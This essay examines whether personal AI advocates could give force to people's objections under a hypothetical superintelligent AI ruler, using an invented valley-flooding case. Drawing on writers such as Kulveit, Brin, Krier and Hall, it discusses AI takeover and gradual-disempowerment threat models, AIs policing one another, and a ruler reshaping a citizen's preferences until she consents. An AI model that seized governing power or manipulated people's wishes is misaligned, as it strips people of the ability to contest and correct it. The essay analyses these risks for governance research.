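# Personal AI advocates for people who object to a superintelligent ruler

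## What an AI advocate would do under a superintelligent ruler

An AI advocate is an AI system that states, refines and argues for the objections of one person or group, called its principal. Researchers have proposed such systems under several names (representative, delegate, agent advocate), mostly to help ordinary people defend their interests against governments, companies and other people's AI. A harder case is a society governed by one AI that knows more and reasons better than everyone in it. People there could still object to its decisions, but their objections might never change anything. Giving each of them an advocate is one proposed remedy.

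### The ruler and the objector

A superintelligent ruler is an AI, far more capable than any human, that makes and enforces society's decisions without needing human approval for each one. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an oracle is an AI that only answers questions, a genie carries out one command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of objectives that may be long-range. The ruler is a sovereign with the powers of a government. It may care a good deal about the people it governs and still get things wrong, and dissent ought to help most in that case.

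What an advocate could do depends heavily on how much more capable the ruler is than humans. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, takes the extreme view that superintelligence is to humans roughly what humans are to ants. In one scenario, humans serve the ants faithfully and come to understand the fungus that is killing the colonies, but cannot explain it because ants cannot grasp infectious disease. In a milder possibility he considers, the AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still weigh in usefully, with a lot of effort and help. Conitzer doubts that the gap would stay so small. If it did, an advocate's obvious job would be to translate between the ruler and the person it represents.

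Suppose the ruler decides to flood a valley for a reservoir that will supply several cities. Four thousand people live in the valley, and one of them, a farmer, objects.

The objector cannot examine the ruler's evidence herself, because the rainfall models, demand forecasts and comparisons with other sites are more than any person could read. Hearing the ruler's plan beforehand might not help her. *Superintelligence 15* points out that when an AI previews its actions, any summary of the future leaves out most of it, so a person will notice a subtle flaw only if the AI directs her attention to it. An AI that is wrong about her values, and does not know how, cannot do that.

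She also cannot answer the ruler's arguments. If she names another site, the ruler can give twenty reasons against it, and she cannot tell whether they are good ones. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Citizens have to be able to follow a government's reasons, recognise arbitrary interference, and judge a track record. Central banks and constitutional courts already know more than the public does, but legislatures can monitor them and take their powers back. A superintelligent authority may reverse this relation, because it would understand the public far better than the public understands it. Rost is discussing an authority with a limited remit. The ruler's remit is wider, so the problem should be at least as bad.

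The farmer also has nothing the ruler needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over society without a sudden AI takeover, argues that states respond to their citizens partly because they depend on them. States need their citizens' taxes, and their police and soldiers can refuse orders. A state that lives on oil revenue can be more independent of its citizens. AI could remove the remaining dependence by generating the taxable wealth, staffing the security forces, and predicting and shutting down protests before they exert any pressure. A superintelligent ruler seems to be the extreme case, though this is an inference from the paper, which is about states and economies that automate step by step. Such a ruler could do without the farmer's taxes, and without human police to clear the valley.

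### Three ways an objection can change a decision

Suppose that the farmer objects and the ruler changes its mind. What could have happened?

A person who objects may have information the ruler lacks. For example, it might not know that she and her neighbours would take half the compensation if they could go on living next to one another. Conitzer mentions that even a vastly superior AI might not know what it is like to be a human being.

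She may have exposed a flaw in the ruler's reasoning. Suppose the ruler knew all about the neighbours but counted the loss as 4,000 separate relocations, leaving out what people lose when a village scatters. She would then have shown that it drew the wrong conclusion from facts it already had.

Or her objection may have had leverage, which is anything that makes ignoring an objection harmful to the ruler or impossible, such as a veto, a court or the power to withhold something. If a court can halt the flooding until someone deals with her complaint, the ruler has to address the complaint whether or not it finds her interesting.

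Information and the exposure of flaws both depend on what the ruler cares about. Telling it how much the residents will grieve does nothing if it gives their grief no weight. Leverage can work on an indifferent ruler, but a veto stops a good reservoir as easily as a bad one. The force of dissent is at stake here, meaning the chance that a *sound* objection changes the decision. A court that must judge the farmer's complaint on its merits adds to that force in a way that a bare power to obstruct may not.

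Dissent may also matter for reasons other than better decisions. Rost draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree under any power that could interfere with them arbitrarily, even a perfectly benevolent one, unless they can effectively contest what it does. A ruler that predicted every sound objection and acted on it in advance would not need dissent to make good decisions, but on Pettit's view its subjects would still be unfree if they could not effectively contest what it did. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer from someone's superior knowledge that they have the right to rule.

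### What the advocate does

The advocate first draws out the person's objection and states it. The farmer may begin by saying only that nobody has the right to drown the valley. Her advocate asks whether more money would settle it, and she says no. It then asks whether moving the whole village together would, and she says it might, if the graves moved too. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. An agent interviews a person about a policy question before any group discussion starts, partly so that the first opinions voiced in the group do not anchor the person's own. The agent then speaks for that person in a discussion with other people's agents, while a separate AI redrafts the policy.

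Eliciting the reasons behind a refusal mainly serves to inform the ruler, which may not have known them. It also raises the question of whose judgement the advocate expresses. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) distinguishes AI representatives that reflect what people would choose for themselves (delegates) from ones that act in people's best interests even against their immediate preferences (trustees). An AI that told the ruler the farmer would be happier in town might be right, but it would be acting as her trustee and would no longer be pressing her objection.

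The next task is to strengthen the objection with evidence and argument. The advocate might rebuild the ruler's cost estimate and find that it prices each household separately, or it might survey the neighbouring valleys for a better site. This work mainly exposes flaws. It informs the ruler only when the evidence is new, so a ruler that already holds every rainfall record learns nothing when an advocate cites them. The advocate also needs access to the material. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), which is about people's challenges to AI-backed decisions, argues that those who review a decision need a right to see the record, and that nobody should be able to set that right aside. An advocate in the valley would need a similar right, or it would have to guess at the calculation it was criticising.

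The advocate then presses the objection in a forum, meaning a court, an appeal body or another place where the ruler's decision can be reviewed. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) anticipates that AI agents will use courts in ordinary business, for instance by suing a supplier that fails to deliver data they bought. An advocate could similarly file to halt the flooding on the farmer's behalf. It would put the new information and the exposed flaw before the ruler, answer the ruler's replies, and continue long after the farmer would have given up. But if the ruler can decline to appear or ignore the result, the advocate can only ask it to reconsider, so the forum must have power of its own. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* calls for prompt, impartial reconsideration that leads to a remedy, and for a forum whose jurisdiction does not depend on the discretion of the provider being challenged.

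An advocate who presses an objection can also succeed for reasons unrelated to its merit. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 deliberations in which agents, each speaking for an AI-written stand-in for a person, divided a budget among four priorities. They measured how close the final budget came to the one each stand-in preferred. Agents did better when they spoke later or were told to write longer messages, cooperate less, or state their preferences in numbers. Instructions to argue more analytically had no significant effect. An ordinary language model drafted the budgets, and a superintelligent ruler may be much harder to sway with length. But an advocate can evidently gain influence by methods that work just as well for a bad objection, and such influence doesn't give dissent any more force.

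### Advisers, mediators and proxies

Several other kinds of AI would sit near the farmer's advocate, and it is easy to run them together.

An adviser informs her but doesn't argue for her. It might explain the ruler's water forecasts in plain language, but she would go into the hearing alone. A mediator serves both sides. The "Habermas Machine", a system that Anthis and colleagues discuss, drafts group statements from participants' opinions and criticisms, and participants often prefer its drafts to those of human mediators. In the valley, a mediator might propose a lower dam that floods only half the farms. That could be a good outcome, but a mediator has no single principal and no duty to keep refusing on her behalf if she still objects.

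*AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (Schneier, 2023) imagines an AI to which people describe their political views in detail and which argues for specific policies on their behalf. It also imagines a pocket device that knows its owner's wishes and votes in the owner's name on a great many issues. The AI that argues is an advocate and the device that votes is a proxy, though one machine could be both. A proxy can vote without giving reasons, but its vote has force only if the count binds the ruler. An advocate's argument doesn't depend on a count, though somebody has to be open to it. The farmer's single vote against the reservoir would be outnumbered by the votes of the cities that want the water, but the strength of her argument about the scattered village wouldn't depend on how many people made it.

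People seem to notice the difference between being represented and being consulted. Anthis and colleagues had 746 participants try three ways of setting an AI safety budget. In one, a single AI interviewed the participant and then wrote the budget alone, which is the closest of the three to a ruler that consults and then decides. In another, the participant's own agent argued for them. In the third, participants joined the discussion themselves. Participants preferred having an agent to the single AI, and most preferred speaking for themselves to either. Compared with the single AI, agents closed 68% of the gap to direct participation in satisfaction and 82% in perceived fairness. These figures measure how people felt about the process, not whether their sound objections changed the budget.

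The valley could have one advocate per resident or a single advocate for everyone. Anthis and colleagues build theirs for individuals, but they note that an agent could also represent an organisation, a community or a viewpoint. Individual advocates would represent the resident who would happily take the money and leave as well as the farmer who would refuse, though the ruler may receive the same complaint several thousand times. A shared advocate could pool everyone's evidence and bargain with whatever the residents can withhold only as a group, so it is more likely to have leverage. But someone would have to decide what the valley objects to. Schneier criticises elections for reducing a voter's many-sided opinions to a few options, and a group advocate would do some of the same.

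### Where the idea comes from

The idea of software that represents citizens predates the technology needed to build it. Anthis and colleagues trace it back to proposals for "e-democracy" in 2005 and "deliberationware" in 2007. They also cite "augmented democracy", a 2019 proposal to pair each citizen with a digital twin.

The philosopher John Danaher makes an objector's case in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and constrain what people can do, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility of machines seizing power. He argues that legitimate public decisions must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it limits both. He illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm shelves goods wherever there is room. The workers know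 why the system exists but cannot find anything without it. Danaher thinks that when decisions coerce people, they must be able to scrutinise the factors that drive the result, not just know the general purpose.

Danaher considers a private AI assistant for everyone as one remedy, extending a suggestion by the writer David Brin and others that citizens should turn recording devices on the authorities. He finds three defects in it. First, the benefits of data go to those who control large datasets, which individuals do not. Second, most people would depend on an expert elite to build their assistant. Third, people with an assistant might still not understand or shape anything. His evidence for this last point is the human-computer chess teams of the time. The best teams were not the ones whose humans understood the game best, because strong players second-guessed the machine too often.

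Danaher rejects the reply that a person's understanding extends into the tools she uses. He argues that legitimate participation takes conscious understanding, which nobody gets from a calculator. He does not rule out the assistant as part of a solution, but he calls his conclusion pessimistic.

Danaher's assistant is an adviser that helps people comprehend. His worries about data and about who builds the assistant apply to an advocate with little change. The chess objection applies less well. An advocate may get the reservoir stopped for a sound reason even if the farmer it represents does not follow its hydrology. Her objection would have had its effect, but she would have lost much of what Danaher means by participation. His premise is also open to dispute. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only through the violations of duties and rights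 that follow from it, and that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those duties in the relevant sense. Even if that is right, it would not help a resident who has a sound objection and no way to get it heard.

The idea entered the literature on AI risk in 2025. Kapoor and colleagues called for user-controlled "agent advocates" as a counterweight to centralised platforms. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, recommends developing "AI delegates who can advocate for people's interest with high fidelity" and who can better keep pace with the competition that is displacing humans. The paper lists this as one of six ways to strengthen human influence, alongside faster democratic processes and institutions that can withstand human obsolescence, but offers no design. Delegates would also address only part of the problem the paper describes. Much of what it expects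 citizens to lose is leverage, such as the state's need for their taxes, and a delegate would not restore that need however well it argued. Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that it would, and they write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for the larger problem.

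## The view that advocates would restore the force of dissent

Several writers expect far more from advocates than Kulveit and colleagues do. The novelist and physicist David Brin thinks AIs could hold one another to account if each stood to gain by exposing the others. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks personal agents could organise people who are now too scattered to bargain. The political economist Andrew Hall thinks such agents could watch officials whom voters have no time to watch. All three assume a world with many powerful AIs and working human institutions, so their arguments can hold in that world but lose much of their strength under a single ruler.

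### Setting AIs against one another

Brin expects built-in ethics to fail. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey laws that forbid them to harm people, but Brin, who wrote one of the later novels in Asimov's Foundation series, came to think such laws could not hold. In a 2023 podcast for the engineering firm Jacobs, he says that superintelligent beings bound by laws become lawyers and interpret the laws any way they want. But people already live among clever, predatory lawyers. When one of them attacks a person, she hires another, and she does not have to win the argument herself or even follow it.

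Brin thinks modern societies restrained powerful people in much the same way. In *Give Every AI a Soul*, a 2023 WIRED essay, he describes markets, science, democracy, sports and courts as arenas where members of an elite compete under rules that limit cheating. He calls this reciprocal accountability and wants to extend it to AI, because soon only AIs will be quick enough to catch other AIs cheating or lying.

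Each powerful AI would first need an identity it could not discard, so it would keep what Brin calls a Soul Kernel in one particular piece of hardware. Most of its work might happen elsewhere, but anyone could query the kernel to check which AI they were dealing with. People and businesses would refuse to deal with an AI that had no kernel. An AI that exposed another's bad behaviour would receive memory, processing power or access to physical resources. In the podcast, Brin imagines an AI that uncovers a plot against humanity being given a quadrillion computing cycles, which it would use to look for more plots. The accused AI would face some form of due process, though Brin declines to design the court.

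This would suit the farmer because nobody has to list the forbidden behaviours in advance. The watchers also get cleverer along with the AIs they watch, so the arrangement might still work when human regulators can no longer keep up. Even if it didn't care about the farmer, a rival AI could discover that the ruler had priced 4,000 separate relocations but ignored the scattering of the village, publish the error and collect its reward.

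However, the rivals would also look for whatever they were rewarded for finding. An AI rewarded for catching liars has no reason to look into an honest mistake about a village. Brin's book on AI seems to cover more than misconduct. Brin (2026), in *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds*, reprints an AI-written account of the book and calls the account accurate. It describes "disputation arenas", formal contests for testing AI systems and proposals for governing them, in which a clear victory, a compromise and a productive stalemate would all have value. The farmer's complaint fits better in such a contest than in a system that rewards AIs for catching liars.

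Brin's writing from 2026 is more urgent. *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (Brin, 2026) calls reciprocal competition "the only method that ever tamed human predators". In an interview, Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he argues for a unique digital licence for every agent and for "white hat" AI that fights bad AI on people's behalf. Anthropic has since tested what happens when AI agents compete, and the results were messy. In *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion* (2026), Brin was not surprised, since he expects agents without well-defined incentives to compete as predators do. He therefore thinks competition must be combined with rules and prizes.

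The rivals also have to be about equally strong. In *AIlien Minds*, Brin (2026) approvingly quotes the observation that an AI-powered attack calls for an AI-powered defence "at the same frontier", and that "parity itself has become expensive". An advocate a generation behind its opponent would presumably not be strong enough.

Brin's evidence is the history of competition between humans, who differ from AIs in at least one important way. Two opposing lawyers are separate people, and neither can copy herself. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AIs can copy, split and merge at will, and that even today a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models. Brin knows that identities are hard to fix, so he wants to tie them to hardware. He claims to know that nothing else could work, but not that this scheme will.

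### Bargaining as a bloc

Krier starts from externalities, which are costs that one person's actions impose on somebody else, such as a factory's smoke reaching its neighbours. Governments mostly respond with regulation, but the economist Ronald Coase argued that the people involved could sometimes settle the matter themselves. On the standard reading of the Coase theorem, if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will keep making deals until no remaining deal would benefit them all. If clean air is worth more to the neighbours than the smoke is to the factory, the smoke stops, either because the factory cannot afford to buy the neighbours' consent or because the neighbours pay it to stop.

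Bargaining requires people to find one another, agree on terms and enforce the agreement. Economists call the effort and expense involved transaction costs. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, argues that these costs are why societies fall back on central planners, who cannot know what each household knows about its own situation. AI could reduce the costs enormously by giving everyone a personal advocate that learned their preferences over many conversations and negotiated for them in real time. In one of his examples, the agent of a family with an asthmatic child sets a high price for diesel trucks to use their street. A delivery truck's agent then works out whether to pay or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, everyone's agents waive the price.

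Krier's most relevant example for dissent is a factory that wants to increase its emissions. A single person in a low-income neighbourhood has little bargaining power, and organising the neighbours takes too much effort. Krier imagines that the agents of 10,000 residents see the proposal, form a coalition in a nanosecond and announce one non-negotiable price for accepting the pollution. He calls this "a powerful digital union". The residents' objections may be the same as before, but the factory now has to deal with them as a group.

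Some invented figures show how this could work in the valley. Suppose the residents own the land and nobody can flood it without their consent. Building the reservoir there would save the cities $430 million compared with the next-best site. Each of the 4,000 residents would need $100,000 to make up for her house and land, and another $20,000 for losing her neighbours when the village is scattered. That comes to $480 million, so flooding the valley would do more harm than good. The ruler leaves out the loss of neighbours, so it estimates the harm at $400 million and wrongly expects a gain of $30 million.

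The residents' agents now share information and find that everyone would accept half, or $60,000, if the village moved together. Those payments would cost $240 million and a new village another $160 million, for a total of $400 million. The cities would still gain $30 million, and nobody in the valley would be worse off by her own reckoning. No resident could have made this offer alone, because she could not promise that the others would come. The fees of human lawyers might also have prevented the deal. Krier imagines that legal work costing $10,000 today might cost an agent pennies. At $10,000 each, legal bills for the 4,000 residents would come to $40 million, which is more than the whole gain.

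This is a good result for dissent. The objection changed the decision, and it did so because it was sound.

But members of a bloc may hold out for more. If every resident must agree, the farmer could demand the entire $30 million. Krier proposes a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the least she would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone receives the same clearing price. Krier argues that a member who exaggerates therefore risks preventing the deal and gains nothing if it goes through.

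That seems too quick. A uniform price that satisfies everybody has to be at least as high as the highest entry, and whoever makes that entry can raise the price by exaggerating. The price could also be ruinous even if nobody exaggerates. If one resident needs $200,000, paying everyone the same amount costs $800 million. The club could instead accept any offer that nine in ten members would take. This would stop a single member from inflating the price, but it could also force the farmer, who is the dissenter, out of her house.

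Krier's other safeguards have a similar drawback. People who keep naming extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a fee based on those prices, and a coalition that vetoed a project would have to reimburse those who lost by the veto. He has in mind homeowners who block every new building near them, and the safeguards make sense for that case. But a sincere refusal is hard to tell from a bluff, and the safeguards would penalize both equally.

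An objection that money can't settle could go to a second kind of negotiation that Krier allows for, in which each person has an equal vote regardless of wealth. He recommends it for fundamental community decisions. It helps the farmer only if the valley votes by itself, because its 4,000 residents would lose a vote that included the cities.

Who holds the rights at the start also matters, as Krier acknowledges. If the cities already had the right to flood the valley, the residents would have to pay them $430 million to build elsewhere. That is $107,500 each, which many of them could not raise however much they loved the place. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who needs cash and sells a factory the right to pollute for too little. He would start from the rights that existing law recognises and leave changes to democratic politics.

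The idea that AI advocates could form a coalition in nanoseconds is so far an assumption, and there is some evidence that current agents are bad at organising themselves. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Hall (2026) gave agents different goals and asked them to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing of substance done. Hall thinks the problem is solvable, and better agents may well do better.

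### Watching those who govern

Hall is mainly interested in what he calls the monitoring problem. Voters have little time to find out what their representatives are doing, which leaves the representatives free to follow their own ideology, make deals with special interests, grandstand or get lazy. Hall would give each citizen a "tireless, automated delegate". It would follow city council and school board meetings, flag decisions that affect the citizen, file comments on proposed regulations, claim benefits she never got around to claiming, and track her representatives between elections.

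His evidence that informed voters improve government is a study of American newspapers by Snyder and Strömberg. More intensive coverage led voters to know more about their candidates, and legislators worked harder. The study supports the case for delegates only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair because a delegate would do something like a reporter's job for one person.

For the farmer, the main benefit would be early warning. A ruler might make thousands of decisions a day, and the farmer might not hear of the reservoir until surveyors arrived. An AI advocate that read everything could have noticed the first rainfall study two years earlier, when changing the site would have meant only redrawing a few maps.

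Delegates can miss things, though. Hall had an AI recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals. It matched the recommendations of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in wording easily flipped its answers. If a million delegates all ran on the same model, an official who wanted to slip something past them could exploit the same weakness in every one.

In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Schneier and Nathan Sanders develop his earlier idea of a proxy that votes in its owner's name. The proxy would check with its owner when it was unsure, and ballots could contain hundreds of items. The most radical version is a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote. Proxies could also choose from a detailed menu of options, so the farmer's proxy could support a lower dam rather than simply accept or reject the reservoir. If everyone had equal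 access to proxies, poorer and less motivated people might take part nearly as much as everyone else.

Schneier and Sanders worry that relying on AI proxies could weaken people's capacity for democracy. People form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so those who leave the arguing to their proxies may lose any sense of personal conviction. This would be especially bad for dissent, because an advocate can only press an objection that somebody still holds.

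In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse"* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers the worry that most people will lose their power once their labour is no longer valuable. He thinks aligned AI representatives would mostly solve this problem by helping people use the power they now have as owners and voters. A representative could invest a person's savings as skilfully as other people's AIs invest theirs, so that she would not fall behind. It could also warn her if shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy.

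Greenblatt sets demanding conditions. Everyone would need a loyal representative that was competitive with other AIs, and they would need it before people were disempowered. He thinks it is somewhat unclear whether good representatives could arrive in time. He also wants companies to deploy models more often, partly to narrow the gap between people's representatives and the AIs that companies use internally.

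He spent about an hour and a half on the post and did not base the word "mostly" on a model or data. He also does not offer representatives as a remedy for every way of losing control. He thinks it pretty likely that AIs with the wrong goals will disempower all humans, and he treats that as a separate problem. A few days later, Kulveit (2025) replied in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that he did not think representatives were "The Solution".

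### Advocates for people who cannot pay

These proposals would do little for poor people if only the rich could afford good agents. Krier expects the cost to fall towards zero, and observes that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. He suggests that, until then, governments or philanthropists provide everyone with a baseline agent, much as public defenders represent people who cannot pay a lawyer.

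One way to do this would be an "agent voucher", modelled on Sweden's school vouchers. The government would give each person credits to spend on their choice of competing services. The credits would be generous for democratic decisions, health care and education but would not cover a dispute about garage parking. Krier recognises that someone would have to decide which services are essential, and he doesn't want to bring back central planning. So he also considers giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power to spend as they like, possibly with extra support for democratic and legal functions.

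The comparison with phones is not very convincing, because an advocate, unlike a phone, has to compete with someone else's. A rich opponent could run a thousand agents for a month while the farmer runs one for an afternoon. Even if agents became cheap, whoever bought the most could still have the advantage.

Vouchers could still do a lot of good among the residents. The farmer's objection would get about as much preparation as the case made by the valley's largest landowner, who might want to sell. But vouchers would not bring her closer to the ruler's level. The public defender arrangement also depends on institutions that Krier can take for granted. The state pays both the prosecutor and the defender, which is tolerable largely because independent courts and professional duties protect the defender. If the ruler issued the vouchers, the farmer would need comparable protection.

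### When there is only one ruler

Krier warns against picturing advanced AI as a "single omniscient brain-God". He expects economics to prevent this, because running an enormous general model for every task is expensive. He thinks companies will instead compress and specialise their models, producing a vast ecology of different agents. Brin compares the single overlord to despotism and rejects it as one of three clichés about AI, along with the corporate castle and the uncontrollable blob. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) also wants people to use each other's AIs as checks on one another, but he would change his mind if he believed that one model by itself could pose a material extinction risk. These are reasons to hope that no superintelligent ruler comes about, or to try to prevent one, but they leave open what the farmer's advocate could do if one exists.

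A single ruler weakens Brin's lawyer analogy most. A person who hires a lawyer gets one roughly as good as her opponent's, and the two argue before a judge who works for neither side. A single ruler would be the opposing lawyer, the judge and the legislature. It would also control the memory and processing power that Brin would offer as prizes, so an AI that embarrassed the ruler would depend on the ruler for its reward. A ruler that wanted to find its own mistakes might grant these rewards willingly, and could find a market in criticism very useful. Rival AIs would then work as auditors, if they were good enough to find any mistakes, but they could not restrain a ruler that preferred not to know about them.

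The bargaining bloc could still discover what people want. Its offer to move the village together is better for everyone than scattering it, and a benevolent ruler that had missed this option should be happy to accept. But the ruler might already have found it, since a superintelligent planner could interview all 4,000 residents itself and would not face most of the obstacles that defeat human planners.

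The bloc of 10,000 residents would lose its bargaining power under a ruler with the final say over property. The residents' demands are "non-negotiable" only if they can refuse a deal, and they can refuse only if someone enforces their rights to the land. Krier gives that job to the state, and concedes that nobody can hold a sovereign to its promises. Without enforceable rights, the residents would have nothing to withhold, and their agents could only petition the ruler, however well they researched the case.

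Monitoring would also keep some of its value. A delegate could still warn the farmer early if the ruler published its plans, and an early objection is easier to accommodate than a late one. But legislators presumably worked harder under newspaper coverage because voters could remove them. If a delegate caught the ruler favouring the cities, voters could not remove the ruler. A legislature of proxies would be similarly weak, because its decisions would count only if the ruler carried them out.

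Greenblatt's claim is about power that people have now, and under an established ruler they might have very little of it. His argument is much stronger as a reason to build advocates before such a ruler takes power. While people still had votes and property, good representatives could help them notice that a single system was taking over the government, and insist on courts or vetoes before they agreed to it.

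*Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (Brin, 2026) suggests why a ruling AI might tolerate rivals. Brin argues that open competition has been far better than hierarchy at finding errors and creating wealth, and that a smart ruler would almost certainly notice this. More speculatively, he suggests that the apparent absence of alien civilisations may mean that most of them fell under central control and stagnated, in which case a prudent AI would try something else. It might become a light-handed "overmind" that sets the rules and lets humans and diverse AIs compete under them.

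The argument about errors is the stronger of the two, since nobody knows why we have found no sign of alien civilizations. But Brin admits that keeping rivals is inconvenient for an AI that is already a monolith. He also thinks that such an AI could easily divide itself into independent units, but might find it hard to keep them separate enough to compete sincerely. Even if it succeeded, the farmer would get a hearing only as long as the ruler found hearings useful.

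## The view that advocates would help little or fail

Jan Kulveit recommended AI delegates in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper he wrote with Raymond Douglas and others, but he does not expect them to solve the problem the paper describes. A commenter under Greenblatt's post doesn't see how representatives would help at all. Both expect ordinary people to lose to large institutions, and neither is writing about a single superintelligent ruler. Kulveit would still build advocates while working on the institutions around them, but if the commenter is right, building advocates is mostly a waste of time.

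### Institutions get representatives too

In *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit supposes that everyone already has an AI representative aligned to them personally. He then points out that companies and states are also agents in society, because they too pursue goals. For the sake of argument, he divides the agency in today's world into 60% for humans, 20% for corporations and 20% for states.

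If companies and states also have AI representatives, theirs will probably be better than those of individuals. Each citizen might have some guaranteed minimum, but anyone who spends more on computation will have a more powerful representative. If companies and states don't have them, someone has to explain how individuals came to have loyal AI while the organisations paying for most of it went without, which Kulveit finds a strange thing to hope for.

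Kulveit doesn't calculate how representatives would change his 60/20/20 split, so the multipliers in this example are invented. If representatives made individuals twice as effective and institutions five times as effective, the 60 would become 120 and each 20 would become 100. The human share would fall from 60% to 37.5%, even though every person could do more than before.

Anyone who sues a large company today already faces a better legal team, but Kulveit thinks AI would increase the company's advantage. Both sides now rely on human brains. The company's legal team is often no cleverer than its best member, and a plaintiff can sometimes outsmart that person. Once AI does the thinking, the company can buy a more capable model than the plaintiff's. Kulveit expects a cheap model to lose to a much newer one given all the computing time it can use.

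Companies also have more to gain than individuals from switching from human brains to AI. A human brain is good at running one person, but a company has to spread its thinking over many employees and loses time and information when they communicate. AI could remove this handicap. Kulveit bets that it is "easier to upload Google, than to upload you".

Giving citizens equally capable models would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a regulator let companies use more agents than a citizen has, but not better ones. A company's agents would share information and pursue one strategy, while citizens' agents would serve people with different goals and might struggle to act together. Individuals' relative influence could therefore keep falling.

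### How strong the argument is

The claim about computing power is a bet, as Kulveit acknowledges. He wants a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the outcomes agents can reach. His research group tried having AIs negotiate with one another, but had to cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. A weaker mind should sometimes win. For example, a mediocre lawyer with a signed contract can beat a brilliant one if the judge enforces contracts.

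A weak advocate might also fail by changing its mind. A commenter on *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* imagines GPT-4 representing an individual while the government runs tens of thousands of copies of a stronger model, and expects GPT-4 to end up agreeing with whatever the government wants. This seems worse for the individual than losing an argument, because her own advocate might then advise her to give up.

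The coordination argument looks weaker. A reply to Kulveit's post points out that representatives with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do, so companies would not have all the coordinating power. The valley fits this reply fairly well. Its 4,000 residents disagree about many things, but a large group of them want to keep the village together, and their agents could cooperate on that without agreeing about anything else. Millions of people with no common complaint would be harder to organise.

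Another commenter there had already tried to solve the problem of unequal computing power by proposing that the government run an equally powerful AI for each citizen, who would set its values. The AIs would debate under fixed rules in a parliament "the size of the populace". The commenter thinks this would work only if the government or a single AI with good values banned competing AI outside the parliament. Otherwise, wealthy people would buy faster and more numerous agents, and reckless people would let theirs run with less oversight.

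A superintelligent ruler could impose this kind of equality quite easily. The farmer's advocate would then be as capable as the advocate of any landowner who wanted to sell. But both would be far less capable than the ruler, unless the ruler limited the resources it used to answer them.

### A state that empowers its citizens

Kulveit concludes that technology aimed at individuals is not enough, and that people need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens", by which he means institutions designed to preserve and enhance individual agency. He thinks representatives would still help at the margin, and he would much rather have them than live in a world where only corporations and states had good ones.

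If one AI already governs, much of what his argument describes is true from the start. The ruler doesn't need to buy a representative and has no rival institutions, and the rough parity between human brains is over. A person's share of agency may also be so small that doubling it makes no noticeable difference.

His remedy is also hard to apply here, because the ruler is the state. Citizens who can't get one decision reversed are unlikely to redesign the government that made it. They would need to build the empowering institutions before the ruler took over, or hope that it would build them itself.

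If the ruler did try to empower the farmer, advocates would be quite useful, since it would want to hear her objection in its best form and might give her somewhere to press it. Kulveit's conclusion therefore makes the value of advocates depend on the kind of ruler they face, rather than making them redundant.

### Where the objections come from

Kulveit's other reason for scepticism would apply even if every advocate were as capable as its opponent. He complains that nearly all purely economic approaches to gradual disempowerment ignore where human preferences come from. If somebody else has changed a person's wishes, an advocate that takes those wishes as given can perfectly represent the changed version.

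Kulveit promised a second post on this. His later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, covers the same ground, although he doesn't present it as the sequel. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. Kulveit remarks that if the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle. Good advocates acting on their instructions would presumably have argued for killing the cattle too.

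The belief died out along with the community that held it. Kulveit thinks this has always limited how much an idea can harm the people who hold it, because ideas have needed living human brains to spread. The limit would not apply to ideas that spread mainly between AIs. In the discussion below the essay, he lists several dangers, including a culture that gradually restricts human autonomy in the name of preventing harm.

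One reader thought the argument would also imply something false. Most ideas can spread without Xhosa brains, so by the same reasoning they should have evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa, yet there are now over nine million Xhosa. Another reader questioned that reasoning, because ideas that can spread without the Xhosa might not have evolved to either help or harm them.

A ruler could change people's preferences directly, so the worry about a ruler doesn't depend on the evolutionary story. Kulveit's February 2026 essay *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* compares people dealing with far more capable AIs to a five-year-old with her parents. Parents can usually change what a child wants, sometimes by coercing or manipulating her, but often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new.

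The ruler might spend a year talking to the farmer about floods and droughts, introduce her to people who were happy after moving, and arrange for her to stay in the new town. If she no longer objected by the end, her advocate would truthfully report that she consents. It would be unclear whether the ruler had persuaded her or worn her down. Pointing out consequences is also part of good argument, so the advocate could not treat every change of mind as suspicious.

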